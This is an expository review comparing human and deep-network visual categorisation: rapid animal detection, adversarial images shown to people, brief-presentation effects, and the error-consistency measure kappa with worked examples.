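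All three conditions had the same instruction and a chance level of 50%, so neither would show that the tests differed. Using d′ does not remove the effect of the test either, because it corrects for a tendency to say yes or no but still measures how well people separate dogs from a particular set of distractors. A network tested on dogs among furniture and a person tested on dogs among foxes would have different tasks, even if both answered "Is there a dog?"

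### A model that matched people in 2007

Computer vision was still well behind people in 2007. In *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*, Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007) tested whether a model that only passes signals forward could match people who saw each picture only briefly.

The researchers collected 600 grey photographs with animals and 600 without. They sorted the animal pictures into four groups of 150: heads, bodies that filled the picture, animals at a medium distance, and small or distant animals. They matched each group with animal-free pictures taken from a similar distance, half of natural scenes and half of man-made ones, to make simple visual cues less useful. They also cropped the animal pictures so that the animal was not always in the middle. Twenty-four people saw each picture for 20 ms, then a blank screen for 30 ms and a noise mask for 80 ms, and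 pressed a key to say whether the picture contained an animal.

The model alternates two kinds of unit, named after the simple and complex cells of the visual cortex. A simple unit stores a pattern w and compares it with its inputs x:

response = exp(−Σ(wⱼ − xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

A simple unit's response is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the inputs differ from the pattern, at a rate set by σ. A complex unit takes the largest response among several simple units that look for the same pattern at slightly different positions and sizes, so the model can recognise a pattern without needing it in an exact place. The first stage looks for edges in four orientations, and later stages look for combinations of them. The model learned these combinations from natural images without labels. Only the final stages used the animal and non-animal labels. The researchers trained these stages on a random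 half of the 1,200 pictures, tested the model on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

The model was right 82% of the time and people 80%. Their d′ did not differ significantly in any of the four groups of pictures. The model and people also tended to give the same answers to the same pictures, with correlations between 0.60 for distant animals and 0.84 for bodies that filled the picture. Serre and colleagues computed these correlations from how often people and the model classified each picture as containing an animal. The correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they look, because two observers who are usually right will correlate on this measure even if their mistakes are unrelated.

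The tie also depends on the timing of the mask. In another experiment, 21 people saw the mask immediately after the picture, after a blank of 30 or 60 ms, or not at all, and they performed better with longer delays. The model's hit rate matched theirs when the mask came 50 to 80 ms after the start of the picture. An earlier mask would have put the model ahead, but people did better than the model with a longer delay or no mask. Serre and colleagues used 50 ms in the main comparison because they estimated that signals from higher areas would start to matter at intervals above about 40 to 60 ms. They left open whether such signals explain the human advantage at longer delays.

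### Deeper networks overtake people

By 2016, networks trained on ImageNet did much better than people on a rapid version of the task. *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* compared 281 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with three networks, including VGG16, which has 16 layers with trainable weights. The pictures were 2,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, half with animals. The workers saw each picture for 50 ms, without a mask, and had 500 ms to press one of two keys.

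To find out what each layer of a network could contribute, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate animals from non-animals using up to 4,096 of the layer's outputs. They used 80,000 ImageNet pictures for training. Accuracy rose from layer to layer and reached 95% at the top of VGG16, or 97% after further training on the animal task. People scored 77.4% on the 1,800 pictures of the main experiment.

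The deadline explains some of that gap. On the other 300 pictures, people scored 74% with 500 ms to answer and 84% with 1,000 ms, and another second made no difference. The 77.4% leaves out the 13.7% of trials on which people answered too late, and counting those as errors would have lowered it. Even 84% is well below the network's score, though the two scores don't come from exactly the same pictures.

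The study also compared which pictures were hard for people and for networks. It scored each picture for people by the share who got it right, and for each layer by the picture's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the picture fell on the wrong side. The match between the two scores improved up to about 70% of a network's depth and then declined, although the later layers were more accurate. In VGG16 the best match came after about ten layers. The full network did better than people on snakes, worms, camouflaged animals and animals in unusual places, while people did better on typical views, such as a cat looking straight at the camera.

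The paper suggests that people rely on features of intermediate complexity when they have to answer quickly. If the later layers corresponded to slower human processing, giving people more time to answer should have made their answers match those layers especially. The match improved only slightly, and by a similar amount for middle and late layers. However, people still saw each picture for just 50 ms, so the experiment doesn't show which layers would match a person who could inspect the picture.

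### Two ways to get a yes or no from 1,000 labels

Jérémie and Perrinet (2023), in *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models*, gave VGG16 the animal question in two ways. The first needs no further training. For each picture, the network assigns a probability to every ImageNet label, and these add up to 1. The researchers used the WordNet hierarchy to find the labels that are kinds of animal and added their probabilities:

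P(animal) = sum of P(label) over all animal labels

The network's answer counted as a yes if its probabilities for all the animal categories added up to more than 0.5. For a picture of a whippet, a network might assign 0.4 to "greyhound", 0.3 to "whippet" and 0.2 to other dogs. Its first choice would be wrong, but its total for "animal" would be at least 0.9, so its answer would count as a yes.

The second method replaces the 1,000 outputs with a single new one, which gives the probability that the picture contains an animal. In the simplest version, the researchers left the earlier layers unchanged and trained only this output, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures. In other versions, they retrained every layer or distorted the training pictures to make the network more robust. They tested the networks on other ImageNet pictures and on the 1,200 pictures from 2007.

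| Version of VGG16 | ImageNet pictures | 2007 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Summed labels, no retraining | 99% | 95% |
| New output only | 97% | 94% |
| All layers retrained | 96% | 92% |
| New output, with flipped, rotated and grey training pictures | 97% | 91% |
| New output, with automatically varied distortions | 95% | 88% |
| Trained from scratch | 64% | – |

The 2007 pictures give the fairer test, because VGG16 had originally learned from ImageNet, and Jérémie and Perrinet describe the 99% as a score on its training data. On both sets, summing the labels worked at least as well as any form of retraining, perhaps because it used everything the network had learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, while the new output had only 2,000 images to learn from.

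For comparison, the paper gives 84% for the 2007 model and 80% for people. Serre and colleagues also reported 80% for people, but 82% for the model. The number 0.84 appears in their paper as the correlation between people and the model for one group of pictures. The two-point difference is too small to affect the comparison with VGG16.

### Is the network's performance "human-like"?

In Jérémie and Perrinet's table, the retrained networks scored 88% to 94% on the 2007 pictures and people scored 80%, so people made between 1.7 and 3.3 times as many errors. These scores do not support their description of the retrained networks' accuracy as "human-like". With summed labels, VGG16 made a quarter as many errors as people.

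The description fits better if the human score comes from a test without a mask. The table below lists scores from six studies of the animal question. In *Ultra-Rapid Categorisation of natural scenes does not rely on colour cues*, Delorme, Richard and Fabre-Thorpe (2000) tested people with colour and grey pictures. In *The time course of visual processing*, Bacon-Macé, Macé and colleagues (2005) varied the delay between the start of a grey picture and a strong mask made of eight rapidly changing patterns.

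| Year of study | Picture in view | Mask, after start of picture | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 20 ms | None | 94% |
| 2000, colour | 32 ms | None | 95.7% |
| 2000, grey | 32 ms | None | 93% |
| 2005 | 6 ms | 44 ms | 85.6% |
| 2005 | 6 ms | 106 ms | 91.4% |
| 2007 | 20 ms | 50 ms | 80% |
| 2009 | 26 ms | None | 95.5–95.8% |
| 2016 | 50 ms | None | 77.4% |

A network that scores 94% or 95% seems about as accurate as people, who scored 93% to 96% without a mask. But these scores come from different pictures, so the table alone cannot show how much the mask matters. The lowest score comes from the study that showed its pictures for longest without a mask. That study's strict deadline lowered people's scores by about ten points in the control experiment, and its online participants, who had a short practice session, may also have done worse than laboratory volunteers. Many of the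 volunteers in the 2000 study had done the task before, and they saw the picture again after every error.

Comparisons within a study give a better estimate of the mask's effect. On the 2007 pictures, performance was about 5% lower with a mask at 50 ms than without one. In the 2005 study, moving the mask from 44 to 106 ms raised scores by about six points, though the difference was not statistically significant. A mask at around 50 ms therefore seems to lower people's scores by roughly five or six points. Without it, people would score about 85% on the 2007 pictures, still some ten points below VGG16 with summed labels.

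So the mask explains perhaps a third of the network's 15-point lead over people on these pictures, and less than half of the gap between the 80% reported in 2007 and the 94% reported in 1996. Colour accounts for a few more points, judging by the 2000 study. The rest probably comes from the pictures, since the 2007 set included many small and distant animals and distractors chosen to match them.

A short interval before the mask can also change how people decide. Bacon-Macé and colleagues asked participants to respond on about half the trials, regardless of the mask. When the mask came after 6 ms, participants responded on 22% of trials, close to the 20% when there was a mask but no picture. They missed more animals at short delays, while false alarms stayed about the same. In a go/no-go task, someone who has seen too little to decide tends to do nothing, which counts as a "no". A network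 that answers "yes" whenever its estimated probability of an animal exceeds 0.5 does not become more cautious in this way.

These scores support only the claim that VGG16 is better at detecting animals in these pictures than people who glimpse them for 20 to 50 ms. The scores don't measure how well people would do with a longer look. An unhurried observer would probably agree with nearly all of the correct answers, since those answers came from people who could inspect the pictures.

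Jérémie and Perrinet also report a correspondence of about 0.84 between the correct answers of people and the network on individual pictures from 2007. If this is the share of pictures on which both were right or both were wrong, some of it follows from accuracy alone. A network that is right 88% of the time and people who are right 80% of the time would agree on about 73% of pictures even if their errors were unrelated. The remaining eleven points suggest that people and the network find some of the same pictures difficult, though each also failed on some pictures that the other got right.

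### Rotated pictures and missing layers

The network differs from people in a way that accuracy on upright pictures doesn't show. When the researchers rotated the ImageNet pictures by random angles, the accuracy of VGG16 with summed labels fell from 99% to 85%. The paper calls this "on par with human performance", but the human scores come from upright pictures.

People detect animals almost as accurately in upside-down pictures as in upright ones. In Rousselet, Macé and Fabre-Thorpe (2004), *Comparing animal and face processing in the context of natural scenes*, 24 people saw both kinds of picture for 20 ms without a mask. Their accuracy for animals was 96.3% with upright pictures and 94.8% with inverted ones. Fabre-Thorpe reports that even oblique angles do not slow the fastest human responses.

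VGG16 also did well on pictures flipped vertically, scoring 96%. Its accuracy fell more at oblique angles. This may be partly because a tilted square picture no longer fits its frame, so the input may have empty corners or lack parts of the scene. Lack of training on tilted pictures seems to matter too. The version trained with automatically varied distortions averaged 91% across all angles. It was also the version closest to people on the upright 2007 pictures, and Jérémie and Perrinet chose it as the best fit to human data for its robustness. Turning the pictures grey lowered the summed network's accuracy by three points, about the same drop as for people in the study from 2000.

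The researchers then removed some of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns across the image, starting from the last. After each removal they retrained the network to detect animals. Accuracy stayed close to the 2007 model's through most of this process and dropped slightly once nine or more layers were missing. The shortened networks were faster but less accurate on rotated pictures. With eight layers removed, the network took 2.7 ms per picture instead of 5.7 ms, and its average accuracy across all angles was 73%, compared with 91% for the full network.

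The researchers also cut each picture into square patches and shuffled them. The networks still recognised animals when the patches were at least 64 pixels wide, a quarter of the picture's width, but accuracy fell sharply with patches of 32 pixels. A network can therefore detect an animal from fairly small parts of it, even when those parts are out of place. This fits the earlier finding that the middle layers of a network match hurried human decisions best. It does not establish that people use the same parts, because the researchers did not test people on the shuffled pictures.

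### Animals and man-made objects

The choice of distractors also affected the networks. Jérémie and Perrinet trained a second version of VGG16 to detect artifacts, WordNet's term for man-made objects. The two questions are independent in principle, since a photograph can show both an animal and an artifact, such as a dog on a sofa, or neither, such as a bare mountain. But in the ImageNet pictures, animals and artifacts seldom appeared together as targets, and most pictures without an animal had an artifact label. The animal network was good at recognising artifact pictures by answering "no animal", and the artifact network could recognise animal pictures by answering "no artifact".

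A network could therefore do well on the animal test partly by recognising furniture and vehicles. To check this, the researchers built a set in which the distractors contained neither animals nor artifacts. The animal network did worse on this set but still scored above 80%. The artifact network could no longer be used in its place, because the absence of an artifact no longer suggested that an animal was present.

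This resembles the experiment in which people looked for dogs among non-animals. In both cases, the distractors made it possible to succeed by answering an easier question than the one in the instructions. The 2007 pictures reduce the problem because half of their distractors are natural scenes, though Jérémie and Perrinet say the set contains the same bias. A network's ImageNet score on the animal question may therefore be higher than it would be with only landscapes and plants as distractors. A fair comparison on that harder set would require showing people the same pictures.

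### Are two choices harder for a network than 1,000?

Jérémie and Perrinet also suggest that, unlike biological vision, a network may find it harder to choose between two alternatives than among 1,000 labels. In terms of accuracy, this cannot be true of a network that already has the 1,000 labels and answers the animal question with its top choice. If it correctly labels a whippet, it has also correctly identified an animal. If it mistakes the whippet for a greyhound, the answer to the animal question is still right. So for any set of pictures:

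P(right about "animal") ≥ P(right label)

The summed version uses a slightly different rule, because many unlikely labels can together outweigh the top choice. Its scores of 95% and 99% still leave hardly any room for a higher score on the full list.

The claim could still be true if "harder" refers to sensitivity. An observer who gets 95% on an unbiased yes-or-no task has a d′ of about 3.3. With 1,000 equally confusable labels, the same d′ would give a score of about 50%. A network that scored higher than this would show more sensitivity with 1,000 labels than with two. But ImageNet's labels are not equally confusable, and the paper does not give VGG16's accuracy with all 1,000 labels, so we can't tell from its tables whether the claim is true in this sense.

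One control experiment supports the claim less than it might seem to. The researchers picked 500 of the labels at random and tested whether VGG16 could separate pictures with those labels from the rest. The retrained version did about as badly as the network trained from scratch. This is unsurprising, because 2,000 training pictures give only about two examples per label, and knowing which random group "whippet" is in doesn't help to place "teapot". The summed version also scored close to chance, which is much harder to explain. If the sum had covered the 500 chosen labels, almost every picture that VGG16 labelled correctly should also have ended up in the correct group.

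The suggestion is more plausible as a claim about learning. A label such as "whippet" gives more information about a picture than "animal" does, so training with 1,000 labels may produce more useful features than training with two. The network trained from scratch on the animal question reached only 64%, but it was trained on just 2,000 pictures, and Jérémie and Perrinet attribute the low score to their limits on computation. A proper test would be to train the same network twice on the same large set of pictures, once with two labels and once with 1,000, and compare both versions on the animal question.

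## Images that fool networks, shown to people with the network's options

Researchers have also compared people and networks on pictures that have no right answer. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved such pictures with a program that made random changes to a collection of patterns and kept the versions that AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, classified with the highest confidence. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence was 88%, about the same as for ordinary photographs, and its confidence for many of the pictures was at least 99.99%.

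AlexNet labelled one of these pictures "crossword puzzle". Firestone (2020) suggests in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that a person would describe it as vertical bars on a swirling black and white background. AlexNet can only output one of its 1,000 labels, whereas a person can describe the bars or say that the picture shows nothing in particular. Other researchers have nevertheless taken such results as evidence that networks and people process images very differently. Nguyen and colleagues called their pictures "completely unrecognizable to humans", but also noticed that many contained something typical of the labelled object, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

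### People choose from the network's labels

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people would agree with the network if they had to use its labels. They recruited about 200 people online for each experiment and showed them 48 of the bred pictures. Each picture stayed in view until the person chose a label. In most versions, people had to guess what a machine had called the picture. In one, they answered the question "What is this?"

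The table shows the results for these 48 pictures. The average agreement comes from a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Labels on offer | Chance level | Average agreement with network | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label and a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
| Network's first and second choices | 50% | 62% | 91% |
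| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |

A random alternative to the network's label is often easy to rule out. For example, AlexNet labelled a round golden blob "bagel", and a person could reject the random alternative, "pinwheel", on colour alone. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the network's second choice, which was "pretzel" for the blob. People's agreement with the network fell by 12 points but stayed above chance.

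People also agreed with the networks to some extent on other kinds of picture. When asked to match a label to one of eight pictures that looked like coloured television static, they chose the network's match 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. For photographs that a network misclassified because of a small altered patch in one corner, people picked the network's wrong label over a random one 73% of the time. Agreement was weakest for altered handwritten digits, at 16% compared with 11% for guessing.

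The last column of the table is easy to misread. With 48 labels, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance, but they agreed on only about five of the 48 pictures on average. Someone guessing would match the network once on average, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match this way. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that, with this method, 45% of people would count as above chance even if everyone were guessing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on as many as half of the pictures.

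Most of the drop from 74% agreement with two labels to 10% with 48 can come from the longer list, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean weaker agreement. In Hacker and Ratcliff's model, where all wrong labels are equally tempting, 74% with two labels corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, and the same d′ would give about 12% with 48.

Agreement varied widely between pictures. A few looked like the object the network named, such as one it labelled a chain-link fence. When people chose from 48 labels, they agreed with the network no more often than chance on 21 of the pictures. The network's label was among people's five most common answers for 63% of pictures, compared with 10% expected by chance. But it was their most common answer for only about a quarter, and its average rank was ninth.

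### Changing the alternatives and the pictures

Dujmović and colleagues then tested how far agreement depends on which alternatives people see. Two hundred people saw ten of the 48 pictures, each with four labels. Half of the participants saw random labels from the original experiment as the three alternatives to the network's label, while the other half saw alternatives the researchers had chosen because they also fitted something visible in the picture. For example, the network labelled a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the researchers chose "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives.

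People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were the chosen ones, where guessing gives 25%. d′ fell from about 0.8 to 0.1, although the pictures and the chance level were the same. GPT-4o's score on ImageNet photographs also depended on whether the wrong options were random or easy to confuse with the right one. Here, however, the network gave "volcano" more than 99% confidence even though its 1,000 labels included all three alternatives.

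People's agreement with the network also depended on which picture they saw. The researchers had five bred pictures for each label and asked one group of people which looked most and least like the labelled object. They then showed those pictures to new participants, who chose between the network's label and random alternatives. The new participants agreed with the network well above chance on the pictures judged most like the object and below chance on those judged least like it, although the network was equally confident about both.

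Dujmović and colleagues used a different method to make new static-like pictures that networks classified with more than 99% confidence. Two hundred people chose which of three such pictures matched a label. Their accuracy was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single picture.

But these tests were also biased. Pictures that other people had picked as the least like their label were almost certain to produce low agreement. In another experiment, the researchers based the alternatives on names that 20 people had suggested for the pictures. Participants chose the network's label slightly less often than chance. This shows that they preferred descriptions based on people's suggestions, but the network's label might still have fitted better than most of its other 999 labels.

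### Resemblance and recognition

Because people agreed with the networks when the alternative labels were random, Zhou and Firestone can conclude that many of these pictures share visible features with the objects the networks name, and that people can find those features once they know the label. This agreement does not show that people recognised the objects, and the researchers think it unlikely that most people did so spontaneously. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Neither a network that must choose a label nor the people in these experiments could make that distinction in their answers.

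Dujmović and colleagues can conclude that the shared features usually narrow people's answers to a group of labels, while the network picks one. High agreement when the alternative labels are random is therefore poor evidence that people and networks classify pictures in the same way. They go further and conclude that the two categorise objects "in fundamentally different ways". The bred pictures alone do not establish this, because the program kept them for their high scores from one network, and another network might disagree with that one too.

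To address this, the researchers selected 20 pictures on which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. When the alternatives also fitted the picture, people's agreement with the networks was about as low as before, and people agreed more with one another than with the networks. This is stronger evidence of a difference between people and networks, though the selection guaranteed that the ten networks would agree.

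Adding a "cannot tell" option would help to separate resemblance from recognition. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) includes one in a test with pictures that networks still classify correctly after heavy distortion. So far, only five people have taken part in a pilot.

### Altered photographs seen for 63 ms

Limiting how long people see a picture can also bring their answers closer to a network's. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. A program altered each photograph until ten networks gave it the other label in its pair, classifying a cat as a dog, for example. The processing included a model of the eye, which blurred the picture towards its edges, where human vision is less sharp. The alterations were large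 enough for people to notice, but changed each pixel by at most 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

Thirty-eight people took part. They saw each photograph for 63 ms, or 71 ms in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast masks of 20 ms each. They had at least 2,200 ms after the last mask to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Because this was ample time to respond, the short presentation and the masks were the main limits on performance.

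People might make more errors on altered photographs simply because the alterations spoil the picture. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern distorted the photograph by the same amount, but when tested on two networks that were not used to make the alterations, it changed their answers on no more than 1.5% of photographs.

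People made more errors with the original alterations than with the inverted ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment and gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. The effect on networks was much larger, as the two networks used as a check gave the intended wrong label to between 57% and 89% of the altered pictures.

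Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which neither answer was right. People might see an airplane altered to make networks label it "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the intended label significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. Making the picture harder to recognize would not explain this, since it would give people no reason to prefer one wrong label over the other. But people who could answer "airplane" might never mention a dog, so the result shows that the alterations influenced forced choices, not necessarily that they would change what people call the picture.

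### What a longer look changes

Elsayed and colleagues say that the altered photographs generally do not fool people who have unlimited time. Their evidence is informal. They invite readers to look at the examples, and they asked 13 people by email about a picture of a spider that participants had often taken for a snake. They suggest that recurrent processing in the brain may protect people who look for longer.

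The effect may not disappear when people have more time. In a later test, Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to classify the cats and dogs. The error rate was 13.5% with the original alterations and 8.9% with the inverted ones. This 4.6-point difference is within the range found with brief viewing. The researchers suggest that the original alterations may hide important parts of the animal that the inverted ones leave visible. If so, some errors in the brief test may also have come from hidden details rather than resemblance to the other animal.

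A short view can also make a small influence easier to measure without changing how the brain processes the picture. In the model used earlier, an observer with two options scores

P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

Suppose an alteration to an image lowers d′ by 0.3. For a person who has only glimpsed the image, with a d′ of 1, accuracy falls from 76% to 69%. For a person who has looked for longer, with a d′ of 4, it falls from 99.8% to 99.6%. The alteration affects the evidence equally, but only the first drop would be noticeable in an ordinary experiment. A larger drop in accuracy with brief viewing therefore does not show that recurrent processing protects people during a longer look.

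Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by showing two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no mask or time limit. In one experiment, people might see two versions of an omelette and be asked which looked more like a cat. Neither was a cat, so recognising the omelette did not help. When the changes were only two brightness steps per pixel, people chose the networks' favoured version 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. People chose it more often when the changes were larger, averaging about six percentage points above chance across all sizes tested. Some shared sensitivity therefore appears even without a brief view, but the effect on people is very small.

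The effect can be much larger if the changes are guided by a network trained to produce stable outputs when pixels change slightly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such networks in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. People saw each altered picture for 200 ms without a mask and chose among nine categories. They picked the researchers' intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Changes of the same overall size guided by an ordinary network did not have this effect.

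In related tests where the aim was only to stop people from giving the original label, presentation times from 100 to 800 ms made little difference. A short view is therefore not the main reason that people agreed with these networks. But if people still see a different animal after 800 ms, the altered picture may be a reasonable example of that animal, in which case neither they nor the network has clearly made a mistake.

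### Two labels and no time limit

People and networks may still disagree when people have only two labels to choose from and unlimited time. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four networks trained to resist small changes to pixels in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. An image generator produced 1,008 pictures on which two of these networks strongly disagreed, with one answering "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and ten of them judged each picture.

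Each network agreed with people on 49% to 51% of the choices for pictures made using that network. The design fixes the average at 50%, because anyone who agrees with one of the two networks must disagree with the other, so scores near 50% don't show that the networks failed completely. One network could still have matched people much better than the rest, but none did.

Pictures made using other networks give a fairer estimate. The four networks agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time on these pictures. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 networks that were not used to make any of the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

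Agreement between people is a much more useful point of comparison for the network scores than the 50% chance level alone. If people had agreed with each other only 67% of the time, the networks would have matched a person's choices as often as another person did. Zhou and Firestone's 74% would be easier to interpret alongside a measure of how often people agreed with each other on the same pictures and pairs of labels.

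## Eight categories at six presentation times

When photographs have a known right answer, researchers can compare which pictures people and networks get wrong, as well as how many. In 2020 and 2021, a Tübingen group reported that people tend to miss the same pictures as other people, and networks tend to miss the same pictures as other networks, but that mistakes overlap much less between people and networks. The people in these studies saw each picture for 200 ms and chose among 16 categories. Their brains may have processed the pictures much as the networks did at first, and reached different answers only because of later processing. Klein and colleagues tested this explanation in 2026 with eight categories and six presentation times, the shortest 8.3 ms.

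### Measuring whether two observers make the same mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared mistakes using a measure called error consistency, written κ (the Greek letter kappa). It needs two observers, who can be people or networks, and a set of pictures that both have classified. Let p_o be the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. Some of this agreement comes from accuracy alone, as it did for the animal pictures. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the share to expect is

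p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A κ of 1 means that the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated observers would. Accuracy alone can't show whether observers get the same pictures wrong. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, a study of children and adults, points out that adults could struggle with pictures that children find easy and still have similar accuracy to the children.

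For example, suppose that a person and a network classify the same 100 pictures:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 20 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 |

The person is right on 80 pictures and the network on 70. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10, so they agree on 70 pictures and p_o is 0.70. Unrelated observers with these accuracies would agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 of the pictures. κ is therefore 0.08 / 0.38, or about 0.21. The calculation doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers, so if the person calls a bear a dog and the network calls it a car, they still count as agreeing.

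*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains these κ values in terms of copying. Two equally accurate observers would have a κ of 0.4 if one copied the other on 40% of the pictures and answered independently on the rest.

κ cannot reach 1 when the accuracies differ, because the largest possible p_o is 1 minus the difference between them. In the example, that maximum is 0.90, which limits κ to 0.74. A bigger difference would lower the limit further.

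κ also becomes unreliable when observers make very few mistakes. If both are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero. If only one is perfect, κ is 0 however accurate the other is. Just short of perfection, single pictures can change the result a great deal, because 1 − p_e is tiny. Klein and colleagues give the example of two observers who both get 96 pictures right and one wrong, and disagree on two more. Their κ is 0.49. One extra picture that both get wrong raises it to 0.66. If they had started with 49 pictures that both got right and 49 that both got wrong, the extra picture would have changed κ by less than 0.001.

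With 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and networks that researchers were trying to measure. The 2025 paper therefore recommends at least 1,000 trials per observer. It also recommends an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

### What the tests with 16 categories found

Geirhos and colleagues used ten people's answers to 1,280 pictures, each of which combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. An answer was right if it named the shape. Average κ was 0.33 between two people but 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Average κ was also 0.07 between a person and CORnet-S, a network with internal loops that its designers modelled on the brain. κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.71, so the two networks made largely the same mistakes despite their different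 designs.

The researchers concluded that people and networks very probably use different strategies. The accuracies support this, since people named the shape 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%. But κ adds little evidence, because with accuracies that far apart it could not have exceeded about 0.12, and the observed 0.07 was more than half of that.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, made a much larger comparison. They tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and rotated, blurred and noisy photographs. The people completed 85,120 trials. By then the best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets, but mistakes still differed. These are some of the networks' average scores:

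| Network | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 0.21 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions | 71% | 0.28 |
| Noisy Student, trained with 300 million extra images | 83% | 0.17 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate of all 52 networks, yet its mistakes matched people's no better than those of AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Better networks made more human-like mistakes on the five sets where people were more accurate than the networks, but not on the other 12. The upper limit on κ may explain part of this pattern, because it rises as a network's accuracy approaches people's and falls as the network pulls further ahead of them.

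When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to these results in 2025, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with networks. The differences between individual networks were less clear, because each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

### Could later processing explain the mismatch?

The mismatch is puzzling because activity inside networks predicts the activity of cells in the primate visual system well. To reconcile the two findings, Klein and colleagues considered whether networks might be good models of the first forward sweep through the human visual system, while feedback, memory or other later processing changes people's final answers. If so, cutting the later processing short should make people's mistakes more like a network's. κ would be near zero when the picture was shown too briefly to see, peak at some intermediate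 presentation time, and fall again as people had longer to look.

To test this, the researchers wanted answers as fast as possible, so they used the touchscreen, eight categories and 800 ms deadline described earlier. The median response time was 694 ms, down from 863 ms in the earlier experiments, where people used a mouse. Presentation times ranged from 8.3 to 267 ms, always with a mask. Each observer completed 5,760 trials over two visits of about two hours. The paper reports eight observers in one place and nine in another.

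The researchers could not use only ordinary photographs, because the ten networks would have classified between 98.2% and 100% of them correctly. So they left some pictures clean, blurred some and added random noise to every pixel of others. They chose the weakest noise and blur that brought the modern networks' average accuracy below 90%. That average fell to 87% on noisy pictures and 83% on blurred ones.

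Four of the ten networks were classics trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Five used newer designs or much larger training sets. Two of these were trained on captioned images with CLIP, and one was an EfficientNet trained with Noisy Student. The tenth, BagNet, can use only small local features of a picture. The researchers included it as a check because it should work very differently from human vision.

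### Turning 1,000 outputs into eight answers

Klein and colleagues averaged each network's probabilities within a category, while other researchers add them up. Under both rules, the network's answer is the category with the highest score. The rules can give different answers when a network is unsure, because the categories differ greatly in size. ImageNet has over a hundred dog classes but only a few elephant classes.

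Suppose "dog" covers 110 classes and "elephant" covers three. Given a badly blurred picture of an elephant, a network assigns a probability of 0.10 to each elephant class, 0.005 to each dog class, and the remaining 0.15 to other classes.

| Category | Number of classes | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 110 | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| Elephant | 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Summing the class probabilities in each category gives "dog", while averaging them gives "elephant". The network assigns each dog class only a small probability, but there are so many dog classes that their probabilities add up to more than half.

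The argument for averaging starts from how often each category appears. During training, a network sees roughly the same number of pictures from every class. In this example, it therefore sees about 37 times as many dogs as elephants, and its probabilities reflect that. In the experiment, dogs and elephants are equally common. Dividing each category's sum by its number of classes removes the advantage that dogs had in training, and the result is the average:

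score(category) = (1/n) × sum of P(class) over its n classes

This is a case of a more general correction, which adjusts a network for how common each class is in the test. Sulc and Matas (2018) applied it in *Improving CNN classifiers by estimating test-time priors* and raised accuracy by 4.0% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

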